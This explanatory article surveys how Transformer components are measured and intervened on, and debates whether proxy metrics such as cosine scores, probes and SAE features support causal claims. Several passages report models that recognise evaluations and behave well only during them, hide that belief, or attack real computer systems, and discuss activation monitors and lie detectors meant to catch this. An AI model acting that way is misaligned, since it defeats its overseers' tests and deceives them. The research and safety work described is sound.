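# Whether claims about how Transformers work can rest on proxy metrics

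## How Transformer components are measured and intervened on

A Transformer is a kind of neural network, and almost every large language model in use today is one. Training sets billions of numbers inside such a model but does not reveal what its parts do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this by working out how a trained model gets from a text to a prediction. Researchers can measure a model's internal values as it runs and infer what each part does. They can also change those values, for instance by deleting a part, and see what happens to the output, but this takes more compute. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from the measurements alone.

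### The Transformer as a running sum

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The predominant design, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is the decoder-only Transformer, in which each position can use information only from itself and the positions before it. The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, typically about 30 in a model with seven or eight billion parameters.

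Each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this fact. They call the running total for each token the residual stream and treat it as a channel that carries information between all the layers, since the stream does no processing of its own.

Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at the current position. Where the head reads from and what it copies depend on separate matrices. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the stream vector by a matrix,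 passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's dimensions. The numbers in the middle are the activations of its neurons. If $x$ is the stream on entering a layer, then

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

These equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each component reads it.

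After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the final stream vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then converts logits into probabilities. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up, so the logit of a token $w$ is itself a sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

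$$\text{logit}(w) = x_0 \cdot u_w + \sum_c \text{output}_c \cdot u_w,$$

where $x_0$ is the vector the model started from at that position, $c$ runs over every head and MLP, and $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding that belongs to $w$.

A component has a direct effect, which is its own term in this sum with everything later held fixed, and a total effect, which also includes the response of everything later. For example, if a vector is added to the stream at layer 10, every component from layer 11 onward receives a different input and, because the components are nonlinear, may write something quite different. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues at length that the additivity of the updates does not, by itself, guarantee anything about what a change will do in later layers.

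Here, a component is anything researchers can measure or remove on its own, such as a layer, a head, an MLP, a neuron, or a direction in activation space. An activation is the vector that a component computes for a given input, and a direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in that vector.

### Four kinds of claim

Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, correctly assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. Researchers have made four kinds of claim about how the model's parts produce this result.

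An importance claim is a claim that the model would do worse at the task without a certain part. It can be true even if nobody knows what the part does. For example, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that removing layer 16 of the open model OLMo cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. This shows that the layer matters without showing what it does.

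An information claim is a claim that a part's activations contain some fact about the input, such as which of the two names occurred twice. A function claim describes the operation a part performs, such as a head copying the name it attends to into the output. Researchers call the heads in GPT-2 small that do this "name movers". An algorithm claim describes how the whole task gets done. For this sentence, the proposed algorithm is that some heads detect the repeated name, others steer the name movers' attention away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name.

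None of these implies another. A head that added the same vector to the residual stream for every input would carry no information about the names, yet the model might fail without it because later layers had come to depend on that constant. Conversely, a layer can hold information that no later component uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) divides claims about features more finely, into six levels, from "some decoder can extract this better than a guess" to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. It warns against treating the levels as a chain of implications.

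### Measuring without intervening

A proxy metric is a quantity that researchers measure without intervening and then use to infer a component's role or importance. The main families are these:

- Angles, sizes and variances of activations: how far a layer turns the stream vector (the cosine-similarity score), how strongly a neuron fires, or how much of the variation across inputs lies along a given direction.
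- Attention patterns: which earlier tokens a head puts its weight on. The name movers, for instance, give the name that should come next an average weight of 0.58 on ordinary prompts of the John-and-Mary type.
- Probe accuracy: how well a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, can read off a property such as the sentiment of the text.
- Direct contribution to the logits: a component's own term in the sum above, which takes one multiplication by the unembedding to compute.
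- SAE scores: a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, and researchers score each feature by how often and how strongly it fires on text of a chosen kind.

Gradients fall between measurement and intervention. They estimate how much the output would change if a component's activation changed slightly, without changing the activation. This estimate can be poor for large changes.

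A single run of the model on a text gives the angles, sizes, attention patterns and direct contributions of every component, whereas deleting components one at a time takes a run for each. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, calculate that testing every head takes as many evaluations as the number of layers times the number of heads per layer: 144 for BERT, an older and small model, and 1,024 for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. These evaluations must be repeated for every task of interest. The survey by Zhang and colleagues therefore recommends using measures of size first, to pick candidates for stricter tests. It rates these measures as correlational, probes as weak evidence of causation, gradients as moderate evidence, and interventions as strong evidence, though computationally demanding and liable to artifacts.

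### Ablation

To ablate a component, researchers choose a set of prompts and a measure of performance, run the model normally, and record the result. They then run it again on the same prompts, but replace the output the component would add to the stream with something else and let the rest of the model continue from there. The difference between the two results is the component's ablation effect.

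Researchers can ablate a component in several ways. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, so it adds nothing to the residual stream. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which removes only the part that varies with the input. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input. Whole-layer removal skips a layer's heads and MLP, so the stream passes to the next layer unchanged. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

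As a made-up example of ablation, suppose the model gives "Mary" a logit of 5 and "John" a logit of 2 on the John-and-Mary prompt. The logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus the incorrect answer's, is 3. If removing one head changes the logits to 3 for "Mary" and 2 for "John", the difference falls to 1, so the head contributed 2 logits in favour of the correct answer on this prompt.

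Accuracy, which records only whether the top answer is right, is unchanged because "Mary" still has the higher score. Yet if these were the only two words in the vocabulary, the probability of "Mary" would have dropped from about 95% to 73%. Now suppose that a second head is also worth 2 logits and that the two effects add. Removing both heads leaves "Mary" with a score of 1 against 2 for the other word, so the answer changes. Someone who removed the heads one after the other and measured only accuracy would attribute the whole effect to whichever head they removed second.

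Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference for exploratory work because many components usually contribute to an answer, and a thresholded metric such as accuracy can make any one of them look wholly responsible or irrelevant. They accept accuracy for testing whether a finished explanation covers the behaviour, since people ultimately care whether the model gets the answer right. The logit difference can be misleading too, because it can rise when the rival answer's logit falls. This often happens when a change simply damages a model that was favouring the wrong answer, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

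### Activation patching

Ablating a component takes away everything it was contributing, relevant or not. Activation patching is more selective, because it changes only what differs between two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
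2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries something that bears on the difference between the two landmarks. To put a number on this, Zhang and Nanda take the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" in each run and compute

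$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals components that process the landmark. If the prompts instead differ in language, with an English sentence replaced by its Italian translation, the experiment reveals components that process language but may miss those that recall facts. Components that respond the same way to both prompts won't show up, even if the model's output depends heavily on them.

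The direction of copying also affects what an experiment tests. The three runs above copy clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising), which tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising, the same as resample ablation) tests whether the behaviour depends on the component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that needs both words raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head alone doesn't, because the corrupted prompt still has a different word in place of "Peace", so an experimenter who used only denoising would miss the head.

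In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions in matched versions, some with a misleading name or comment (such as "odd" where the code tests for "even"), and patched the residual stream between versions in four models. Patches worked best around layer 2 at the altered word, around layers 10 and 11 at a handful of intermediate tokens, and around layers 23 to 26 at the final token. The median best score was about 1 at the altered word and the final token, and about 0.5 at the intermediate tokens. These results are good evidence of where the conflicting information sits and that it affects the answer. They do not show what algorithm the models use, and the paper presents them as a way to narrow the search for the components involved.

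### From evidence to claim

A case in Quirke (2026), *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows how much the four kinds of claim can differ. Quirke identified five attention heads in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were important for answering questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these questions and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. Probes could read the type of question from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the ablation damage. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the heads determine which operation the rest of the model performs.

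Quirke then copied the heads' activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But a matched control, the same patch between prompts that asked for the same operation, raised it by 1.338. The heads were carrying something broad about the prompt. The function claim therefore failed, although the importance and information claims held.

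All but one of those tests were interventions, yet exposing the mistake took a further intervention with a control. Purely observational evidence is weaker. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it, because something in an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations produces refusals, that rules out this explanation for the conditions tested, but it still doesn't show that the model normally refuses by that route.

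On their account, a measurement without intervention supports a claim about information and nothing stronger. Yet researchers regularly use such measurements to make the other three kinds of claim, about importance, function and algorithm. They use angles to decide which layers matter, attention patterns to say what heads do, and SAE features to describe how a model reasons.

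## Four views on the evidence a claim about a component needs

Critics of basing claims about function on proxy metrics want different things. Some want every such claim to rest on an intervention. Others think researchers trust interventions too readily as well, and a third group cares less about how a claim was established than about whether anyone can use it. Defenders argue that many uses of these metrics require no claim about function. A researcher can hold one of these views about pruning a model and another about explaining how it does arithmetic.

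### Claims about function need interventions

This view is older than computers. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described a patient who had lost almost all his speech and whose autopsy showed damage to the left frontal lobe. Neurologists have drawn conclusions from lesions ever since. A region might be active during speech without helping to produce it, but this is much less plausible if people who lose the region also lose their speech. Neurologists also look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs speech but spares vision and another does the reverse. This rules out the possibility that any sufficiently large injury would have had the same effect.

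Morcos, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). Researchers had often searched such networks for units that respond to a single class of image, such as cats, and it was natural to assume that these tidy units did much of the work. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a class selectivity score,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

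where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then ablated units and found that selectivity was a poor predictor of how much the network's performance suffered.

This counts against inferring importance from selectivity. It doesn't count against claims about information, since a unit that fires only for cats does carry information about cats. Overall performance is also a poor measure of effects confined to one class. If a network classifies images divided evenly among 1,000 classes, and only the images in the cat class depend on a certain unit, losing that unit can lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

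A claim about a model's algorithm needs a more specific test than ablation, because many different algorithms would fail if they lost the same part. Geiger and colleagues proposed one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose a model can add three numbers, and someone claims it adds the first two, holds the result in a particular component, and then adds the third. Given 1 + 2 + 3, the model answers 6. The test repeats this run but overwrites the component with its activation from a run on 10 + 20 + 30. If the claim is right, the component now holds 30 and the model should answer 33. If the component holds the sum of the last two numbers, the answer should be 51. If it holds a copy of the first two numbers' sum that no later computation uses, a probe may still find the sum there, but the answer will stay at 6.

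Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is activation patching in which researchers also predict the network's answer. The predicted answer is wrong for both of the original problems, so damage to the network alone is unlikely to produce it. Researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's under the same swap. In the theory of causal abstraction, such matches define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

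Joshi and colleagues, whose example of a model refusing harmful requests showed how little a probe can establish, put the argument in general terms. They borrow a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Association: do certain activations $h$ go along with refusal $y$? In symbols, does $p(y \mid h)$ differ from $p(y)$?
- Intervention: does refusal become more or less common when researchers set the activations to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$? This compares $p(y \mid \text{do}(h := \tilde{h}))$ with $p(y)$, where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes.
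- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, which the model answered when it should have refused, would different activations have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Researchers can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with one activation changed, but Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim, which belongs on the top rung, also has to specify what stays fixed. For example, the question "Would the model have refused?" could be about the total effect of the change, which includes how later components respond to it, or the direct effect, which holds those components fixed.

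In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods used to support them. Readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as stronger than the methods supported. This figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use for anything a probe can find. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

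They argue for strictness on practical grounds. An edit to a model's knowledge may revert when someone paraphrases the question, and a steering vector (a direction added to the activations to change behaviour) may work on benchmark prompts and fail elsewhere. Neither failure shows up in results on the tested prompts. If a claim states what causes what, and under which assumptions, people at least know what to check before they rely on it.

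### Cheap measurements suffice for limited purposes

A defender of proxy metrics can accept all of this. Pearl's ladder limits what researchers can conclude from a measurement, but many uses of measurements need only a weak conclusion.

Ablating every pair of attention heads for every task is impractical, since a model with 1,024 heads has more than half a million pairs. A score that picks out promising candidates is therefore useful for screening even if most of them turn out not to matter, because each false lead wastes only one ablation. Misses are a more serious problem because nobody ablates the components that the score discards. A careful researcher would therefore also ablate a random sample of the discarded components.

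In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that an SAE feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. If that holds up, researchers could use those connections to choose which features to intervene on without trying them all.

An engineer who wants a smaller model can use the cosine-similarity score to find the layers that change the direction of the residual stream least, delete those layers, and rerun the benchmarks to check whether the smaller model is good enough. Because of this check, the engineer doesn't have to believe that the score measures importance in general, a belief that Hinostroza and colleagues attack.

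A probe is the right tool for describing what a representation contains. It can test whether a layer's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, whereas ablating the layer tests whether the model's output depends on that layer.

The argument is perhaps strongest for monitoring. A monitor reads a model's activations while it is responding and raises an alarm when they resemble activations that have previously accompanied some unwanted behaviour. It can give useful warning without identifying the cause of that behaviour. It also has to run on every response without degrading the response, which rules out ablation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic wants such monitors because its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the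 text may miss more of what the model is doing.

One recent way to read activations is to have a language model describe them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so it doesn't directly encourage the text to be true. Even so, when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then corroborated these cases with independent methods. A defender of proxies would want people to work this way, using the reading to decide where to look and another method to confirm what it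 suggests. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Measuring also leaves the model undisturbed. After an ablation, later layers may receive inputs unlike any they received in training, and their response may have little to do with how they normally behave. A measurement describes the run that actually took place, which is the one that matters to someone trying to find out why a deployed model did something strange.

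The weakness of this view is that a correlation may not hold in new cases. A barometer keeps working because air pressure and weather stay related in the same way from year to year. A probe trained on crude lies, however, might be responding to something that merely accompanied lying in its training examples, and then miss a different sort of lie. Its makers can test it on other kinds of lies without knowing why it works, but only on the kinds they think of. So the more a monitor has to catch behaviour that nobody has seen before, the more its users need to know about causes.

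### Interventions need interpreting too

An ablation experiment at least shows that changing one thing changed another. In their position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers too often treat this as sufficient evidence for a proposed mechanism. They write that "Validation is not identification." Validation means finding that the intervention had the expected effect. Identification means showing that only the proposed mechanism could have produced that effect, and this always requires further assumptions.

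For activation patching, they list three assumptions. The components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive, and the score must reflect the property that the claim is about. Other methods have their own assumptions. Someone who ablates a neuron to test whether the model uses a concept assumes that the concept is encoded in that neuron rather than spread across thousands, and that the ablation removed all of it. Someone who explains behaviour by SAE features assumes that the SAE found the model's own units of representation, although another SAE might have divided the same activations differently.

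Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt a practice from economics. An economist who claims that an extra year of school raises wages has to explain why the people who stayed in school were otherwise comparable to those who left, so critics know what to challenge. Similarly, Lin and Liu think an interpretability paper should state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy and assumptions behind it, stress-test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

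To show the need for this, they audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, three did so partially, and two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, kept them apart.

The audit is weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, one person did all the coding, and researchers can reason carefully about their assumptions without giving them a dedicated section. In their follow-up audit of 30 papers, two coders also found no dedicated sections. But those coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would hardly show up, and they agreed on how to classify the disclosure of assumptions for only 57% of the papers. Lin and Liu acknowledge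 most of these limits and say that their position doesn't depend on the counts. That seems right, because a causal claim needs assumptions whether or not most papers state them. However, listing assumptions doesn't make them true, and their proposal would require testing only one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a more demanding proposal. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. It had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to seem to respond by chance.

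The paper presents a small equivalent for language models. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained BERT model with random weights, then trains a probe on the activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe does better than chance.

A network with random weights scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so its activations still depend on whether a review contained the word "terrible", and a probe can learn to use that. The activations therefore do contain information about sentiment, but it doesn't follow that training built something in the network to represent it. Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the false positives in the dead salmon fMRI study, but it doesn't help when a probe's result is well above chance yet no better than a random network's.

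The remedy is to compare each finding with a stated alternative. The simplest is the same architecture with random weights, analysed in the same way. Other alternatives take less computation or test something more specific: a model with a single layer reset, a partly trained version of the same model, or the original model with the labels shuffled. If the real model beats all $B$ random versions, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. A probe for sentiment might easily do better on the real model than on random ones and still detect something that the model never uses.

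Interventions can also mislead when several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour, which the paper calls overdetermination. Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name into the output, and either alone would be enough. A common test of a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. A circuit containing only A passes this test, and so does one containing only B. Neither circuit can be made smaller, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't help choose between them. A researcher who finds A first may claim that it is the only mechanism.

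*Dead Salmons* makes the point general with a definition. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of explanations that a researcher is willing to consider. The researcher also chooses the questions that an explanation should answer, such as "what happens if we ablate B?", and gives each question $q$ a weight $w_q$, with the weights adding up to 1. If $a_q$ is the model's true answer, $\hat{a}_q(e)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, and $D$ measures the gap between them, then for a finite list of questions the expected error of the explanation is

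$$\text{error}(e) = \sum_q w_q \, D\big(a_q, \hat{a}_q(e)\big).$$

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of $\mathcal{E}$ minimises this error, not counting differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. In the example, two circuits share the lowest error. More data of the same kind will not separate them, but asking other kinds of question may. Ablating A alone, then B alone, then both would show that either head suffices. If several explanations still tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

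The same reasoning applies to causal abstraction. A high score on interchange interventions shows that one algorithm fits the network, but an incompatible algorithm might fit as well. Someone who believes that the network implements one particular algorithm has no reason to reject this point, since they too need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the others that fit.

These requirements apply to people who make claims. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and accepts purely descriptive statistics for purely descriptive questions. To that extent it agrees with those who defend easy measurements.

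### Usefulness is the test

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been working towards a near-complete account of how neural networks compute. It would now pick problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and judge its methods by whether they helped solve those problems.

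Nanda and colleagues' central term, "proxy task", is easy to confuse with "proxy metric". A proxy metric stands in for an intervention, whereas a proxy task stands in for a safety goal, which they call the North Star. If the goal is to catch a future model that is secretly working against its developers, a proxy task might be to uncover an objective that other researchers have hidden in a current model. Researchers may use any number of interventions to complete the task.

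Nanda and colleagues argue from their own experience with SAEs, which they worked on for much of 2024. They measured progress mainly by how closely an SAE could reproduce a model's activations while using few features. The scores improved, but it was never clear what a given score meant, or whether a somewhat more accurate SAE would help anyone learn something new about a model. They learned more from trying to use SAEs. For instance, they had predicted that probes built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. SAEs did prove useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. The team scaled back its SAE research, and Nanda and colleagues doubt that they could have made this decision with any confidence from the reconstruction scores alone.

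Their example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Researchers there subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. They did this without a full account of how the model detects a test. But using the 8% to judge how the model would behave unobserved means assuming that the subtraction didn't itself cause some of the misbehaviour, which is the sort of causal assumption Lin and Liu want researchers to state.

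Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every serious attempt at deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how progress on the task could fail to bring progress on the goal, to test on different data, and to change or drop a task that no longer tracks the goal. They add that a proxy task can itself test understanding, because a researcher who claims to know how a model does something can make a prediction that might turn out false, and check it.

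This answer works when someone notices that success on the task no longer means success at the goal. Joshi and colleagues raise the case in which nobody notices. Success on a proxy task is informative about the goal only if it rules out methods that would pass the task and fail the goal, so we still have to ask what the evidence identifies. *Dead Salmons* adds that a method can look useful by luck if no one compares it with a null. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different concern, that research on understanding will die out because it has to compete with methods that never look inside the model. Nanda and colleagues would not regret this in every case. They tell researchers to try simple methods first, such as reading what a model writes or changing its prompt, and they count a predictive test of understanding as a legitimate task.

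Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. It used to aim mainly to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how they interact. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is a growing need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems have misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems. Those investigations often have to establish what caused the model's decision. A team that judges its work by usefulness can therefore still need the kind of causal evidence required under the first view.

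### Where the views part

The table sets out roughly what each view would accept as adequate evidence for the four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Interventions are necessary | Proxies suffice for limited purposes | Interventions need interpreting | Usefulness is the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Performance falls after ablation | A cheap score, for a shortlist or for pruning followed by a test | An ablation effect that exceeds a stated null, with assumptions disclosed | Changing the component helps with a proxy task |
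| Information | A probe can read it | A probe can read it | A probe does better than on a randomised network | A readout works on new data and beats simpler methods |
| Function | Patching changes the output as the claimed operation predicts | Measurements suggest a hypothesis only | The same patching result, plus tests against rival explanations | The claim yields correct predictions or reliable control |
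| Algorithm | Interchange interventions give the answers the algorithm predicts | Measurements suggest a hypothesis only | The same result, plus a report of other algorithms that fit equally well | A partial account is enough if its predictions hold |

The views are closest on information claims, where all of them accept some kind of readout. They differ most over what researchers may infer from one kind of result to another:

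- whether a small turn of the residual stream, a large activation or a striking attention pattern says anything about a component's importance or function;
- whether a model uses the information that a probe can read;
- whether a component with a small ablation effect plays a small role, given that other components may compensate for its loss;
- how far the result of an ablation depends on what the experimenter puts in the component's place;
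- whether an intervention that produces a behaviour has found the route by which the model normally produces it;
- whether a cheap measurement that agrees with interventions on some models and tasks deserves trust on others.

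## Does a layer that barely changes its input matter little?

Hinostroza and colleagues tested whether the amount a layer changes its input shows how much the layer matters, and concluded that it is a poor guide. Several groups have relied on the expectation that removing a layer that changes its input only slightly will do little harm, both to shrink models and to draw conclusions about how models use their depth. The expectation is natural because removing a layer that returned its input unchanged would not affect a Transformer's behavior.

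The usual measure of how much a layer changes its input is the cosine-similarity score. Suppose a calibration dataset (text that researchers run through the model only to take measurements) contains $N$ texts, text $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, and layer $l$ turns the stream vector for token $j$ of text $i$ through an angle $\theta_{ij}$. If $x_{ij}$ is that vector on entering the layer and $y_{ij}$ is the vector on leaving it, then

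$$\cos\theta_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}\cdot y_{ij}}{\lVert x_{ij}\rVert\,\lVert y_{ij}\rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(l) = 1 - \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\cos\theta_{ij}}{N\,n_i}.$$

The double sum is the average cosine, with every text given equal weight.

A layer scores 0 if it doesn't change the direction of any vector, and 1 if its outputs are on average at right angles to its inputs. The score doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so a layer that doubled every vector would also score 0.

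Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, explain why a layer with a low score might be dispensable. If a layer adds only a small vector to the residual stream, deleting it barely changes the next layer's input. The next layer's output should therefore also stay close to normal, as should the outputs of the layers after it. They expected errors to accumulate, which would make early layers harder to remove than late ones.

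*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) still uses this reasoning. It labels certain layers "idle", inferring that they contribute little new information because the cosine similarity between their inputs and outputs is very high (above 0.95 for layers 23 to 28 in one example).

### A counterexample with three layers

The weak step in the argument is "and so on up the stack". A later layer might greatly magnify a small difference in its input. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that therefore no score above zero, however low, guarantees that a layer is safe to remove. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any $\epsilon > 0$, they construct a Transformer that classifies every input correctly but misclassifies every one when its lowest-scoring layer, whose score is exactly $\epsilon$, is removed.

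The simplest version has three layers and a stream of three numbers. Every input starts as the same vector and belongs to class A. After the last layer, the model outputs A if the first number is larger than the second, and B if the second is larger. The third number's final value doesn't affect the output.

Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first. Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to the first number and subtracts 100 from the third.

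| | Full model | Score of the layer | Without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 100) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | (layer removed) |
| After layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Answer | A | | B |

Layer 2 hardly changes the stream's direction because the third number is so much larger than the one it changes. But the answer depends entirely on layer 2, because the number that layer 3 multiplies is 1 if layer 2 is present and 0 if it isn't. Replacing 100 with a larger number $M$ throughout makes layer 2's score about $1/(2M^2)$, which can be arbitrarily small.

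Layers 1 and 2 have to add constants that don't depend on their input, and each does this through a fixed vector that its MLP adds at the end. The published proof sets both MLP matrices to the identity in these layers, but then each layer would also add a copy of its input, and the stream after layer 1 would be (0, 2, 100). Setting the second matrix to zero instead gives the states in the table, so this mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

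The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that training produces models like it. The example needs a later layer that amplifies a small change, and a large number in the stream that doesn't affect the answer. Trained models do have a few very large dimensions that can dominate a cosine. Whether they also amplify small changes is harder to say in general, and may depend on where in the model the change occurs. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports experiments that skipped one layer and measured the effect on the computations of all later layers. The layers in the second half of the models depended very little on one another. If that is typical, a small change late in a model has less chance to grow than an early one.

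### The score in three trained models

To find out how the score does in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues needed a direct measure of how much a layer matters on a given dataset. They used the drop in accuracy after removing it, scaled by how far the full model is above chance. If $A$ is the full model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ is its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, then the accuracy-based relevance of the layer is

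$$\text{relevance}(l) = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\ 0)}{A - r},$$

provided that $A$ is greater than $r$. For example, suppose a model gets 80% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would get 25%, and removing a layer brings it down to 58%. The model was 55 points above chance and is now 33 points above, so the layer's relevance is $1 - 33/55 = 0.4$. A relevance of 1 means that the model has fallen to chance or below, and a negative relevance means that it does better without the layer.

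They computed both measures on ten datasets for the middle 28 of the 32 layers in each of three open models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are plainly important and would have been outliers. In all three models, layers that turned the stream more tended to matter more, but the correlation had a magnitude of 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit to the score accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy loss.

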